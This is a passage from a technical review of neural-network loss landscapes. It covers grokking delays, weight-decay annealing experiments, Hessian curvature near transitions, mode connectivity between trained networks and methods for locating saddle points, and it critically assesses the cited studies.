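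*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, by Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), predicts how long the drift lasts. The theory assumes that networks that memorise have larger weights than networks that have found the general rule. If V is the squared weight norm and γ is the rate at which it shrinks, then

delay ≈ (1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post)

where V_mem is the value when the network first fits the training data and V_post is the value after it generalises. The optimiser in most of their experiments was AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and also shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. This fraction is the learning rate times the weight-decay strength, so the delay should be inversely proportional to both.

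Across 293 runs, mostly on modular addition, the delay varied inversely with weight decay (R² = 0.97) and learning rate (R² = 0.92), as predicted. It also correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio (r = 0.91). In another task, where the network had to find which three inputs determine the answer, the weights grew after memorisation instead of shrinking. The theory predicts no delay in that case, and none occurred in any of 15 runs.

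The formula predicts individual runs less well. In ten runs of addition modulo 97 with different random starts, the average delay was 1,000 steps and the average prediction was 1,251. But the predictions were almost uncorrelated with the observed delays (r = 0.02), so they did not identify which runs would have longer delays. The delays ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps in multiples of 200, which limits what this comparison can show.

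V shrank more slowly in these runs than it would have under weight decay alone. Weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, which multiplies V by 0.998, a rate of 0.002. The observed rate was 0.0014, presumably because the network must keep fitting the training data as its weights change. Truong and colleagues conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by about 40 per cent, but that figure compares V's rate with the rate for the weights, 0.001.

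Their argument that there is no barrier also has a gap. Where the training error is exactly zero and flat, its gradient cannot balance weight decay, so a network that memorises perfectly must move. But it may move only a short way, to a point where a small gradient does balance the decay. In the one-weight example from earlier, the best fit at r² = 3.31 is not stationary under a penalty either, yet at β = 1 the network settles nearby at r² = 3, behind a barrier. The analysis by Boursier and colleagues is stronger on this point because it describes a continuous path along which the weights can shrink while the network stays in the set of good fits, but it applies only to very weak penalties.

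Networks can generalise without small weights. Zhang, Shang and colleagues built an experimental optimiser, WanD, from their sampling method. On modular addition, it took about as long as AdamW but almost eliminated the delay, and it often ended at solutions with large weights. Small weights may still explain the delay under AdamW.

A gradual process inside the network can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) analysed the final layer separately from the rest of the network in three tasks that show grokking. The last hidden layer got steadily better at separating the classes long before test accuracy rose, while the final layer remained fitted to the training examples. This favours accounts based on slow drift over those in which the whole network jumps at once. They also traced one well-known case of grokking on MNIST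 to an unusual training set-up that initially damaged the hidden layers, so not every delayed rise in test accuracy needs a theory of transitions.

The shrinking account of grokking directly rivals Ersoy and Wiesner's proposal that noise carries the network out of a metastable state. The inverse relation with weight decay is not enough to distinguish the two, since a stronger penalty can also lower a barrier. A better test is to switch off weight decay as soon as the network fits the training data. If shrinking drives the change, progress should stop or slow greatly. A network sliding away from a saddle of the error should continue, and one held in a minimum that the penalty created could escape sooner.

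### Transitions in the spectrum of the weights

In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) look for the transition in the weight matrices. For a large random matrix W, the eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill a continuous band. Training adds a signal from the data. Once the signal is strong enough relative to the randomness, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the signal. Physicists and statisticians call this a Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

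Park and colleagues solve a case with a single weight matrix that must learn a target matrix of rank 1. With learning rate ε, each step of gradient descent replaces W with (1 − ε)W plus ε times the target. The random part therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε per step, while the signal grows. For ε below 1, their equations give the step at which the eigenvalue separates:

t = ln(1 + σr^¼) / (−ln(1 − ε))

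Here σ measures the size of the random starting weights, and r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. For σ = 1, r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the transition comes after 69 steps.

The error is a quadratic function of the weights, with a single minimum and no saddle. In this example it falls by 2 per cent at every step, including at the transition, when it has reached a quarter of its starting value. The network's structure changes sharply there without a plateau, a barrier or a jump in performance. An isolated eigenvalue is therefore not evidence that a network has passed a saddle.

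The two events can still coincide. In a linear network with hidden layers and small starting weights, a singular value grows as the network leaves a saddle, and this growth can lift the value out of the random band. Simulations by Park and colleagues show similar spectral changes in nonlinear networks and on real data sets, where the spectral description and the saddle account could both apply.

Varying the size of the starting weights can distinguish this kind of explanation from one based on saddle points. In the solvable case, raising their scale σ from 1 to 4 delays the separation from step 69 to step 160, because the signal must outgrow more randomness. In a linear network that starts near a saddle, larger starting weights shorten the delay instead.

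## Experiments that raise and lower the weight penalty

The saddle account also predicts how accuracy changes with β, independent of training time. If β rises slowly and each network trains to convergence, accuracy should stay near one level, drop, and then stay near the next. The Potsdam group has looked for this pattern by annealing networks on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

### Gaussian data

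Ersoy and Wiesner began in 2025 with an easy task. They drew two inputs and one output from a Gaussian distribution in which every pair of variables had a correlation of 0.999. They used 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 for testing. Their networks had one or two hidden layers of 15 sigmoid units. As they raised β, they recorded the error and the distance of the weights from the origin. Plain gradient descent and AdamW gave the same results.

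With one hidden layer, the error rose continuously to its maximum while the weights moved smoothly to the origin. With two hidden layers, the error and the weights' distance from the origin both jumped. The data were the same, so the extra layer must account for the difference, as Ziyin and Ueda's theory predicts. The paper's abstract swaps the two kinds of transition, but the body describes them correctly. The abstract of the workshop version, Ersoy and Wiesner's *Exploring L2-Phase Transitions on Error Landscapes*, contains the same mistake.

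The number of outputs does not by itself explain the two transitions in the networks with two outputs. If two inputs and two outputs were all equally correlated with one another, as the variables in the first experiment were, their input-output covariance matrix would have rank 1, and the linear theory would predict a single transition. For the second experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner made a covariance matrix by rotating a diagonal one in small random steps until the inputs and outputs were strongly correlated. Such a matrix generally has two distinct feature strengths. They call this distribution three-dimensional, probably by mistake, since three dimensions with two outputs would leave only one input and one feature. A run with two outputs and equal correlations would have shown whether the number of transitions depends on the number of outputs or the number of features.

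These experiments also provide little evidence about nonlinear learning. For Gaussian data, the best possible prediction is a linear function of the inputs, so a sigmoid network cannot improve on a linear one. The results show that the linear theory's pattern persists with a sigmoid activation, but only on a task of this kind.

### Fresh starts and the direction of the sweep

If the steps in β are coarse, a steep but continuous change looks like a jump. Hysteresis is a better sign of a first-order transition, because it requires two minima at the same β. Ersoy and Wiesner tested for it in the network with two hidden layers and one output by restarting from new random weights at every β. The transition moved to a lower β than in the annealed sweep. Near the transition, some networks collapsed to the trivial solution while others still learned the task, and this mix of outcomes was more noticeable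 with narrower hidden layers.

This is good evidence that two minima coexist. It does not measure the full hysteresis loop, because a randomly initialised network starts in neither of the two states. A sweep that starts in the trivial state and reduces β would give the lower end of the loop.

The clearest published numbers come from a linear network in Ersoy and Wiesner's 2026 paper on grokking. The network had two features and two hidden layers of 10 units each, and Ersoy and Wiesner changed β in steps of 0.01. The table compares the drops they observed with the values from the exact theory.

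| Feature strength η | Equal-loss point | Learned state vanishes | Observed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.351 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.411 | 0.42 |

The paper describes this sweep as raising β in one appendix and lowering it in another, but the results fit only a rising sweep. Above β = 0.411 the stronger feature has no learned state, so a network coming down from a larger β could not acquire the feature at 0.42. A rising sweep without much noise should keep each feature until its learned state vanishes. The first multiples of 0.01 above the two vanishing points are 0.36 and 0.42, which is where the steps occurred. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the small offset from theory to a bias in the output distribution, but the sweep's 0.01 increments are enough to explain it.

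The agreement also means that the sweep did not locate the equal-loss points, which are about 0.07 lower. Critical values read from an annealed curve are therefore best treated as the points where metastable states end.

### Curvature change points

Ersoy and Wiesner computed two measures of the error surface's curvature at each trained network. Where the surface is level, the scalar curvature is twice the sum of the products of all pairs of Hessian eigenvalues, and the Gauss–Kronecker curvature is the product of all the eigenvalues. Both formulas need a correction where the surface slopes. In the Gaussian experiments, both measures changed at the transitions, so Ersoy and Wiesner place the edges of basins there.

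A simpler explanation is that the network had moved, since almost anything computed from the weights jumps when they do. In the one-weight example, the lowest minimum switches at β = 1, and the curvature of the error at the network's position drops from 22 to 6. The curvature is positive at both positions. The concave stretch that causes the jump lies between them, where a sweep that always found the lowest minimum would take no measurement.

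The curvature of the shallow networks also had change points, yet in a linear network with one hidden layer the loss has only one minimum at each β, so there is no barrier to cross. Past the onset, the weights stay at the origin, so the curvature stays constant. The method will therefore find a change point at the onset whether or not a basin ends there.

The calculation raises further doubts. To keep the product of the eigenvalues from being zero, Ersoy and Wiesner discarded every eigenvalue below 10⁻¹⁰. Taken literally, this rule also removes the negative eigenvalues, which distinguish a saddle from a minimum. The number of eigenvalues left can change at a transition, and that alone could make the product jump. The scalar curvature avoids this problem. Its printed formula has the wrong powers in the slope correction, but this error affects the size of the values more than where they jump.

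### A penalty on the internal code

In the experiment with the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the network had to predict the outputs from a noisy internal code with two variables instead of reconstructing its input. At large β, the output became trivial.

According to the abstract, this experiment used MNIST and showed that curvature change points identify transitions under another penalty. But the body describes Gaussian data, and the results include only the error, the divergence and the weights. Without curvature measurements, the experiment supports only the claim that the error changes in steps.

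Ladewig and colleagues point to a similar sequence of transitions in the information bottleneck, a method that compresses an input while keeping information about an output. For Gaussian variables, that method also picks up directions in the data one after another as the trade-off between compression and retained information changes. The two penalties could therefore produce similar steps because both depend on the same covariances, even if the error landscapes over the weights are quite different.

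### Handwritten digits

MNIST is the only task in this series that a linear function cannot solve well. The earlier 2025 paper found five transitions there but did not interpret them. In December 2025, Ersoy and colleagues also measured the accuracy on each digit and compared three separately trained networks. They used the Adam optimiser with batches of 64 images and stopped training at each β after five epochs (passes through the training data) without improvement.

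All three networks went through the same five marked transitions, T₁ to T₅, and their error and loss curves were indistinguishable. Smaller transitions became visible at higher magnification. The largest error was about 2.3 (ln 10), the cross-entropy of a network that gives all ten digits equal probability.

The three networks started from different positions at β = 0. The paper calls these positions minima, but the error may not have a minimum. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its last layer always lowers the cross-entropy, so the weights can keep growing. In that case, the starting points are where training stopped. This does not undermine the transitions, because any positive β gives the loss a minimum at finite weights.

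At some transitions the network lost several digits at once, and at others only one. Ersoy and colleagues infer a hierarchy of features from this sequence. The digits are unlikely to be the features, at least in the sense of the linear theory. Telling ten classes apart can involve up to nine independent directions in the outputs, and one direction can help to separate several digits, so losing it would affect all of them.

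Accuracy per digit can also make a gradual change look abrupt, since it counts only the network's highest-scoring answer. A network whose output doesn't depend on the image gives the same answer every time, so it can score 100 per cent on one digit and zero on the other nine without recognising any of them. The simultaneous jumps in error and weight norm are firmer evidence of a transition, because both can vary continuously.

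### Other learning rates and reference points

Ersoy and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.05 and found qualitatively similar results. They used 0.0015 for most experiments because it reduced the differences between repeated runs while still letting networks escape shallow minima. That choice makes the close agreement between the three networks less surprising.

A sweep with a learning rate ten times as high, 0.015, had its transitions at the same β values. If noise were carrying the network over barriers, the higher rate should have moved the transitions to lower β. Their stability suggests that the network stays in each minimum until the minimum vanishes, as in the linear sweep, although a shift smaller than the spacing of the β values would have gone unnoticed.

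In another check, the penalty pulled the weights towards a reference point other than the origin:

L(θ) = E(θ) + β‖θ − θ_ref‖²

Ersoy and colleagues use the name *Pathfinder* for raising β with a freely chosen reference point. They placed θ_ref between the networks just before and just after T₄, and the main transitions remained. This is a mild test, because that reference point lies close to the path the network had already taken towards the origin. A reference point well away from that path would give more information about the rest of the landscape.

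### Are the basins concentric?

Ersoy and colleagues conclude from the matching curves that the landscape consists of "concentric, hierarchically nested phases" arranged by distance from the origin, but the curves are much too weak as evidence to establish this.

Except at a tie, networks that reach the lowest loss at a given β will usually have the same error and weight norm, because both come from the point where the line of slope −β touches e(s). Three successful searches for the lowest minimum should therefore give identical curves whatever the landscape looks like elsewhere, even if good networks occupy a few narrow valleys. The experiment usefully shows that training is reliable along this path, but not that the basins surround the origin.

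The networks' different starting positions do not help much, because the three networks may be little more than rearrangements of one another. Reordering the 128 units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's function or the norm of its weights. With two such layers, every solution has up to (128!)² copies, all at the same distance from the origin.

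Distance from the origin also cannot determine the error, because random weights with the same norm as a trained network will usually classify digits no better than chance. If there are shells, they are features of e(s), which describes only the best network at each norm, and not of the whole surface.

One could measure e(s) more directly with the penalty from the one-weight example that pulls the squared norm towards a chosen target. Repeating the search from many starting points at each target would trace the curve through the intervals that annealing skips. It would also show whether the curve bulges upward there, which can only be inferred from the present sweeps.

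The three networks also learned from the same images. In simulations of linear networks with one hidden layer, Ladewig and colleagues found that the transition points shift from one finite training set to another, so the average over many sets looks smeared. Training digit networks on different subsets of MNIST would show whether the order in which digits disappear is a stable property of the task.

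### Effective rank in nonlinear networks

Ladewig and colleagues compared their linear theory with two nonlinear cases. The first was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 units, trained on Gaussian data. In 20 runs, the error and the singular values of the weight matrices jumped much as they do in a linear network, at similar values of β in every layer. They note that this is expected because a linear function is already the best solution.

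In the second, more demanding case, Ladewig and colleagues analysed existing weight matrices, supplied by Cardozo Licha, from the digit networks of Ersoy and colleagues. Such matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so Ladewig and colleagues used the effective rank. To calculate it, they divided the singular values by their sum to get proportions, then raised e to the power of the proportions' entropy. Two equal singular values have an effective rank of 2, while values of 1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of 1.36.

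At large β, the effective rank was similar in all layers and jumped at the transitions. The architecture of a sigmoid network does not force its layers to agree, so this agreement supports the idea that features disappear in groups of directions. Below β of about 0.02, the effective ranks of the layers drifted apart and individual singular values no longer appeared suddenly. Ladewig and colleagues conclude that a linear description fails in this range.

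The linear theory fails in the range of β that contains the networks that fit the digits best, so it describes the later stages of the network's collapse, when the weights are small, better than it describes a well-trained network. Transitions could still occur at lower β, but the number of singular values would not tell us how many.

The effective rank also has a limitation near the origin. It depends only on the proportions of the singular values, so it stays the same when a matrix shrinks by a factor of a million, and it is at least 1 for any nonzero matrix. The weight norm shows the trivial network at the origin more clearly.

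### Evidence from other groups and architectures

All the annealing experiments described above come from one group and use small, fully connected networks. Other groups have varied the strength of weight decay for different purposes, training each network from scratch. Their results are relevant to parts of the saddle-point explanation but do not replicate the annealing experiments.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) trains a fully connected network with AdamW for 100,000 steps, five times at each of five strengths of weight decay.

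| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Final effective rank of first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 116 |
| 0.3 and above | none | 1 |

At a weight decay of 0.3 and above, the weights shrank almost to zero and test accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 per cent. This resembles the trivial phase and is independent evidence that strong decay can leave a network no better than chance. The experiment tested no values between 0.1 and 0.3, so the change could be either a jump or a steep decline.

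Elsewhere in the table, effective rank rose as weight decay increased from 0.01 to 0.1, whereas in the linear theory a stronger penalty can only remove features. Two differences in method could matter. The networks trained for a fixed time, so those with weak and strong decay may have been at different stages. AdamW also applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the error, so its end points need not be minima of the loss with an L2 penalty.

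For transformers, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) has a much finer grid, with 1,890 networks trained on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 45 weight decay strengths and 42 learning rates. Training used an ordinary L2 penalty and the full data set at every step, so there was no mini-batch noise. The boundary between networks that only memorised and networks that grokked was fitted with a curve along which the learning rate is inversely proportional to weight decay.

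The inverse relation between learning rate and weight decay at the boundary is what one would expect if the weights must shrink by a certain amount before training ends. A transition in the minima would put the boundary at a fixed strength of weight decay, because the learning rate does not move the minima of the loss. This grid therefore maps how far networks get in the available time. Annealing the same small transformer would test more directly for a transition in the minima.

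*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) examines both fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. It tracks sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in networks trained at the edge of stability, where sharpness is about as large as the learning rate allows. Stronger weight decay caused a transition to much lower sharpness in fully connected networks, but damped the oscillations in convolutional ones. The transition concerns curvature during training, not accuracy at convergence, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the accuracy basins. The results do show that the response to weight decay can differ in kind between architectures, so it is risky to extend the digit results to convolutional networks without running the sweep.

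## Measurements of curvature at a transition and of paths between basins

A sweep over β produces networks on both sides of a jump but none in between, where the boundary lies according to the saddle account. Ersoy and colleagues tried to examine this gap with Pathfinder, their penalty with a movable reference point. They measured the curvature of the error near the digit network's transition T₄ and looked for low-error paths between separately trained networks.

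### How Pathfinder moves a network

Pathfinder anneals a trained network under the penalty β‖θ − θ_ref‖², raising β from zero in small steps and retraining to convergence at each one. It stops when the network comes close enough to the reference point θ_ref or β reaches a set maximum.

With a well-placed reference point, the method can hold a network at points in the error landscape where the ordinary penalty cannot. In the one-weight example, annealing with the ordinary penalty skips the concave stretch of the error. With the penalty β(r − √2)², increasing β moves the weight smoothly from 1.82 towards √2, and the weight lies inside the concave stretch from β ≈ 10.5 onward.

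Wherever training has converged, the gradient of the error cancels the gradient of the penalty, so it has length 2β‖θ − θ_ref‖ and points towards the reference point. No eigenvalue of the error's Hessian can be below −2β there, because the loss would then curve downward in that eigenvector's direction and training would move the network away.

### The fiftieth eigenvalue

Ersoy and colleagues again placed the reference point between the networks just before and just after T₄, and tracked the fifty largest eigenvalues of the error's Hessian as the network approached it. Nine stayed clearly above zero, and most of the others stayed near zero. The fiftieth, which they plotted separately, fell below zero near the transition. They call this "direct evidence of saddle-point formation".

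The meaning of the result depends on how they sorted the eigenvalues, which they do not state. The Hessian has 118,282 eigenvalues, one for each weight in the network. If "largest" means highest in value, a negative fiftieth eigenvalue implies that at least 118,233 are negative. This is impossible because more than 60 of the 784 pixels are black in every MNIST image, so the weights from them to the 128 units of the first hidden layer cannot affect the error. (If black is not coded as zero, these weights act as extra biases, and the same number of directions have no effect.) The Hessian therefore has more than 7,600 eigenvalues of exactly zero, and the fiftieth highest cannot be negative. If they sorted by value, the drop below zero is numerical error.

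The eigenvalues may instead be sorted by absolute size. Power iteration, a common method for large matrices, finds them in that order. A negative fiftieth eigenvalue would then show that the error curves downward in at least one direction, as the saddle account predicts. But the fiftieth eigenvalue may belong to a different direction at each step. If a positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size swap ranks, the plotted value changes sign even though neither eigenvalue has changed much.

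Small negative values also need an error estimate. In *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, Frye (2020) counted an eigenvalue as negative only if it was below −0.00001, even though the network was linear and small enough for its critical points to be known exactly. Ersoy and colleagues give no such threshold.

The account makes a sharper prediction about the lowest eigenvalue of the error's Hessian: it reaches −2β just as a minimum of the loss vanishes in a smooth bifurcation. In the one-weight example, the outer minimum vanishes at β = 1.385, where the curvature of the error is −2.77. Typically only one direction becomes unstable, so a test should compare the single lowest eigenvalue with −2β. Its eigenvector would show whether the unstable direction leads towards the network on the other side of the jump.

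Ersoy and colleagues attribute the negative curvature to the loss, but their figure shows the Hessian of the error, and the loss cannot curve downward at its own minimum. The reference point is unlikely to be the saddle itself, since it lies between two trained networks and the easiest path from one to the other may bend away from it. They could also have used β and the distance at each step to calculate the length of the error's gradient, which must be zero at a saddle of the error.

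The nine large eigenvalues are not specific to the transition. Their number matches the nine independent output directions of a ten-class network, and the Hessians of trained classifiers commonly have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reports that most eigenvalues are near zero for small networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. According to *High-dimensional SGD aligns with emerging outlier eigenspaces* (2024), the few large eigenvalues depend on the data and stay separate from the rest throughout training. Most of the landscape may therefore have the "canyon-like" shape that Ersoy and colleagues infer at T₄.

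### Paths between five minima

Separately trained networks usually end up far apart in weight space. They show mode connectivity if a continuous path of low error joins them. Ersoy and colleagues trained five networks without a penalty and used Pathfinder to pull networks from one of these solutions to another. The text and the figure caption give different networks as the reference point but the same result. The error changed by about a hundredth of its maximum of 2.3, and β stayed on the order of 10⁻⁶.

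A hundredth of 2.3 is about 0.02, which is small compared with the error of an untrained network but not with that of a trained one. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) reports fully connected networks trained on MNIST to a loss of 0.018, including a small weight penalty. If the digit networks fit about as well, a change of 0.02 would roughly double their error. The paths are flat compared with the five marked transitions, but barriers about as high as the error at the minima could still separate the networks.

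Pathfinder can also fail to record the top of a barrier. The network can converge only where the error's gradient points towards the reference point, meaning that the error rises in that direction. Beyond the top, the error falls in that direction, so the network slides down the far side without converging.

The error recorded as β increases can understate the barrier between two minima, as it does in the two-weight network with error (ab − 1)². Suppose the network starts at (1, 1) and the reference point is (−1, −1). As β rises to 0.25, both weights keep the same value t, which satisfies β = t(1 − t). This value falls to ½, and the error climbs to 0.56. The next increase in β sends the network to (−1, −1), where the error is zero. Every path between the two minima must pass through a point where ab = 0 and the error is 1, but the recorded error never exceeds 0.56.

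The tiny values of β are better evidence for a low path. In noise-free training, the loss never rises at a fixed β, so the error cannot exceed its starting value by more than the largest β times the initial squared distance. For networks 100 units apart and β = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 0.01. However, Ersoy and colleagues trained the digit networks with mini-batches and chose a learning rate that let them leave shallow minima, so noise could have carried a network over a higher barrier. Measuring the error during training, not only after convergence, would show whether this happened.

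### Curve-finding

Earlier methods examine the whole path. Garipov and colleagues fix two trained networks as the ends of a curve and train the curve between them. The curve can be two connected straight segments or a smooth Bézier curve, and a single set of weights, θ, determines its shape. At each training step, they compute the loss at a random point on the curve and adjust θ to lower it. After training, they measure the loss at 121 points along the curve.

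| Data and network | Loss at the ends | Highest loss on the straight line | Highest loss on the Bézier curve | Most training images misclassified on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.018 | 0.657 | 0.024 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-158 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 99% |

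VGG and ResNet are families of convolutional networks, and CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On MNIST, the loss rises by only 0.006 along the curve, less than a third of the change that Ersoy and colleagues call flat. MNIST is also an easy test, because even the worst network on the straight line classifies 98 per cent of the training images correctly (last column). On CIFAR-10, the worst network on the line between two VGG-16 networks does no better than guessing.

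Networks along the curves make different mistakes, so the curves do not merely rescale one network. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end network with those of a network further along the curve. From about 40 per cent of the way along, this pair did as well as the two separately trained end networks did when their predictions were averaged.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used the nudged elastic band, a method from chemistry for finding the easiest route for a reaction. It places a chain of networks between two minima and moves each one downhill only at right angles to the chain, so that networks near the top don't slide down to either end. It adds more networks where the error between neighbours is too high. The highest error on the final path is an upper limit on the lowest barrier between the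 two minima.

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average error was 0.016 at the minima and 0.032 at the highest point of the path. For a small network with one convolutional layer, the values were 0.54 and 0.64. Draxler and colleagues do not rely on the ratio of the two errors alone, because it can be large simply when the error at the minima is close to zero. They also report when the error first falls below the barrier during ordinary training. For ResNet-20, this happened in epoch 104 of 136, so the barrier is low even compared with the error late in training.

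Ersoy and colleagues present Pathfinder as requiring less computation than curve-finding. This is uncertain, because Pathfinder trains to convergence at every value of β, while Garipov and colleagues report that an epoch of curve training usually takes less than 50 per cent longer than an ordinary epoch.

### Reordering the hidden units

Part of the distance between two networks comes from the arbitrary order of their hidden units. Weight-permutation methods reorder the units of one network to match those of the other, then measure the loss along the straight line between the two networks. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier as the highest loss on this line minus the average loss at its two ends. It also cites a 2023 result by Ainsworth and colleagues, who found pairs of networks whose barrier disappeared after reordering.

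Reordering hidden units can also join solutions that no zero-error path connects. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks with invertible weight matrices. The determinant of such a matrix cannot change sign without passing through zero, so the solutions form separate pieces. Swapping two hidden units reverses the determinant's sign and moves the network to another piece.

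Reordering is not always enough in practice. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that the activations of averaged networks can lose much of their variance even after alignment, and that Jordan and colleagues devised a separate correction for this. Transformers have further symmetries. Some of their normalisation layers allow any rotation of the signals (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025), so matching two transformers may require rotations as well as reordering.

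### Mode connectivity in 2025 and 2026

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) extended curved paths to other kinds of networks by connecting two diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and two small models that match images with captions. Like Pathfinder, the method alternates between moving a network towards a target and training it. It moves a few layers at a time, because moving all of them at once failed, and then rescales each layer to keep the variance of its weights constant. For several layers, the final distance from the target did not quite reach zero.

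Yao and colleagues also give a simple reason why separately trained networks lie at similar distances from the origin. Standard initialisation gives each layer the same variance in every run, and training with the same settings largely preserves this match. Equal weight norms at β = 0 are therefore weak evidence for concentric basins.

*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) shows that networks that solve physical equations also have a high barrier on the straight line between trained networks and a flat curved path connecting them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained on about 983 million tokens. Pairs of these transformers still had a barrier between them after alignment, but it was considerably lower along a path with one trained bend. The paper also proves that the solutions of narrow networks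 can form separate pieces, and that different optimisers can end up in different pieces with a barrier between them.

Connectivity therefore depends on the size of the network and is not guaranteed. Barriers provably disappear as one-hidden-layer ReLU networks become wide, but *Model Merging* (2026) points out that this is not a general theorem for deep networks. Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare units explain the effect of width. Two hidden units can exchange roles without raising the error if a third temporarily fills in for one of them.

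### Connected minima in a landscape with saddles

An error landscape can have flat paths between the best networks and saddles elsewhere. If we add a second hidden unit to the two-weight network, the error becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². Starting from a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0, we can reduce the first unit's weights to zero while increasing a₂b₂ to 1, then move the first unit's weights to −1 while reducing a₂b₂ to zero. If we keep the sum of the two products at 1, the error stays at zero, so this path connects the two minima that a barrier separated in the narrower network. The origin is still a strict saddle with an error of 1, and training from small weights still slows down there.

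Mode connectivity is evidence about the lowest level of the error landscape. It is consistent with the best networks sharing one basin, but it does not show whether a saddle or a concave stretch separates that basin from the next. Testing this requires a path between networks of different accuracy, one from each side of a transition.

### Why saddles are hard to find

Saddles are difficult to locate directly in large networks. Gradient descent moves away from them, so researchers use other methods, such as minimising the squared length of the gradient, which is zero at every critical point, including saddles. However, the search can stop before reaching zero. If g is the gradient and H the Hessian, the slope of ½‖g‖² is Hg, which vanishes when g is zero but also when g points in a direction in which the error surface has no curvature. Frye calls both cases gradient-flat points. Newton's method,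 which uses the Hessian to calculate where the gradient should vanish, can stall at the same points.

One of Frye's examples is a function of two variables that equals ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 40 along the line y = 0. Its slope there, x³ − 6x + 9, is zero only at x = −3, but has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2. A search for critical points that starts to the right of √2 can settle there, although the function has no critical point nearby.

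Frye tested the search methods on a linear network whose critical points are known exactly. The best method, Newton-MR, succeeded in 80 of 100 runs. The results closely matched the known critical points only when the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. Looser limits gave misleading values for the error and the number of descending directions.

The same method did much worse on a nonlinear network trained to reconstruct MNIST images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. Only 14 per cent of the searches ended at likely critical points, 28 per cent ended in gradient-flat regions, and the remaining 58 per cent reached neither. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) concludes that earlier reports of critical points need careful reinterpretation. Frye's thesis applies this to the 2014 experiments by Dauphin and colleagues,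 which did not state a cutoff for the gradient and may have found gradient-flat points instead of saddles. The best-known measurement by Dauphin and colleagues depends on those searches, although their theoretical argument that saddles are abundant does not.

Frye also tested a classifier with an L2 weight penalty, which should help because it adds curvature in the many directions that do not affect the error. About 90 per cent of the searches still passed through a point where nearly all of the gradient lay in directions without curvature.

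The elastic band is a more promising way to find the saddle at T₄, because it starts from two known minima. It could trace a path on the penalised surface between the networks before and after the transition, at a value of β where both are minima of the loss. Newton-MR could then refine the highest point on the path until the gradient of the loss vanished, and the Hessian there should have a single negative eigenvalue. Following this saddle as β falls would show whether it leads to a saddle of the error. *Loss landscapes meet Morse Theory* also leaves to future work the search for saddles with one descending direction that connect low-loss regions. The digit network should need only modest computation, since Draxler and colleagues report that one elastic-band search takes about as much as training the network once.

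## Evidence on how the data shape the basins and the solution reached

According to the saddle account, the training data determine the levels of the error landscape and therefore what a network learns. If so, changing the data should shift the levels even when the network stays the same, and networks trained on the same data should reach similar solutions. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second.

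### Changing the covariances in a linear network

The error of a linear network depends on the data only through three covariance matrices, so one can change a single aspect of the data and calculate the effect. Ladewig and colleagues did this for a network with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs, using feature strengths of 0.5 and 0.25. They correlated the two inputs (by 0.4 in one example) but kept the covariances between inputs and outputs fixed. This breaks the alignment condition that the exact theory relies on. The table shows the effect for outputs of variance 1.

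| Correlation between inputs | Onset of learning (β) | Second transition (β) | Error at the best rank-1 saddle | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.257 | 1.69 | 1.63 |

The error at a saddle equals the total variance of the outputs minus the eigenvalues of ΣᵧₓΣₓₓ⁻¹Σₓᵧ that belong to the learned features. Correlating the inputs changes these eigenvalues from 0.25 and 0.0625 to 0.3125 and 0.0595, which lowers the saddle. The onset does not change, because it depends only on the largest singular value of the input-output covariance matrix. A sweep over β that recorded only the onset would therefore not detect this change in the landscape.

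The learned directions also rotate as β changes. At the onset, the network uses only the first input for its strongest feature. The input direction of that feature has turned by about 15 degrees by the second transition, and by about 29 degrees as β approaches zero. It turns because the network learns to subtract some of the second input, which varies with the first input but not with the first output. This subtraction removes irrelevant variation. When inputs are correlated, a feature's direction therefore depends on the penalty as well as the data.

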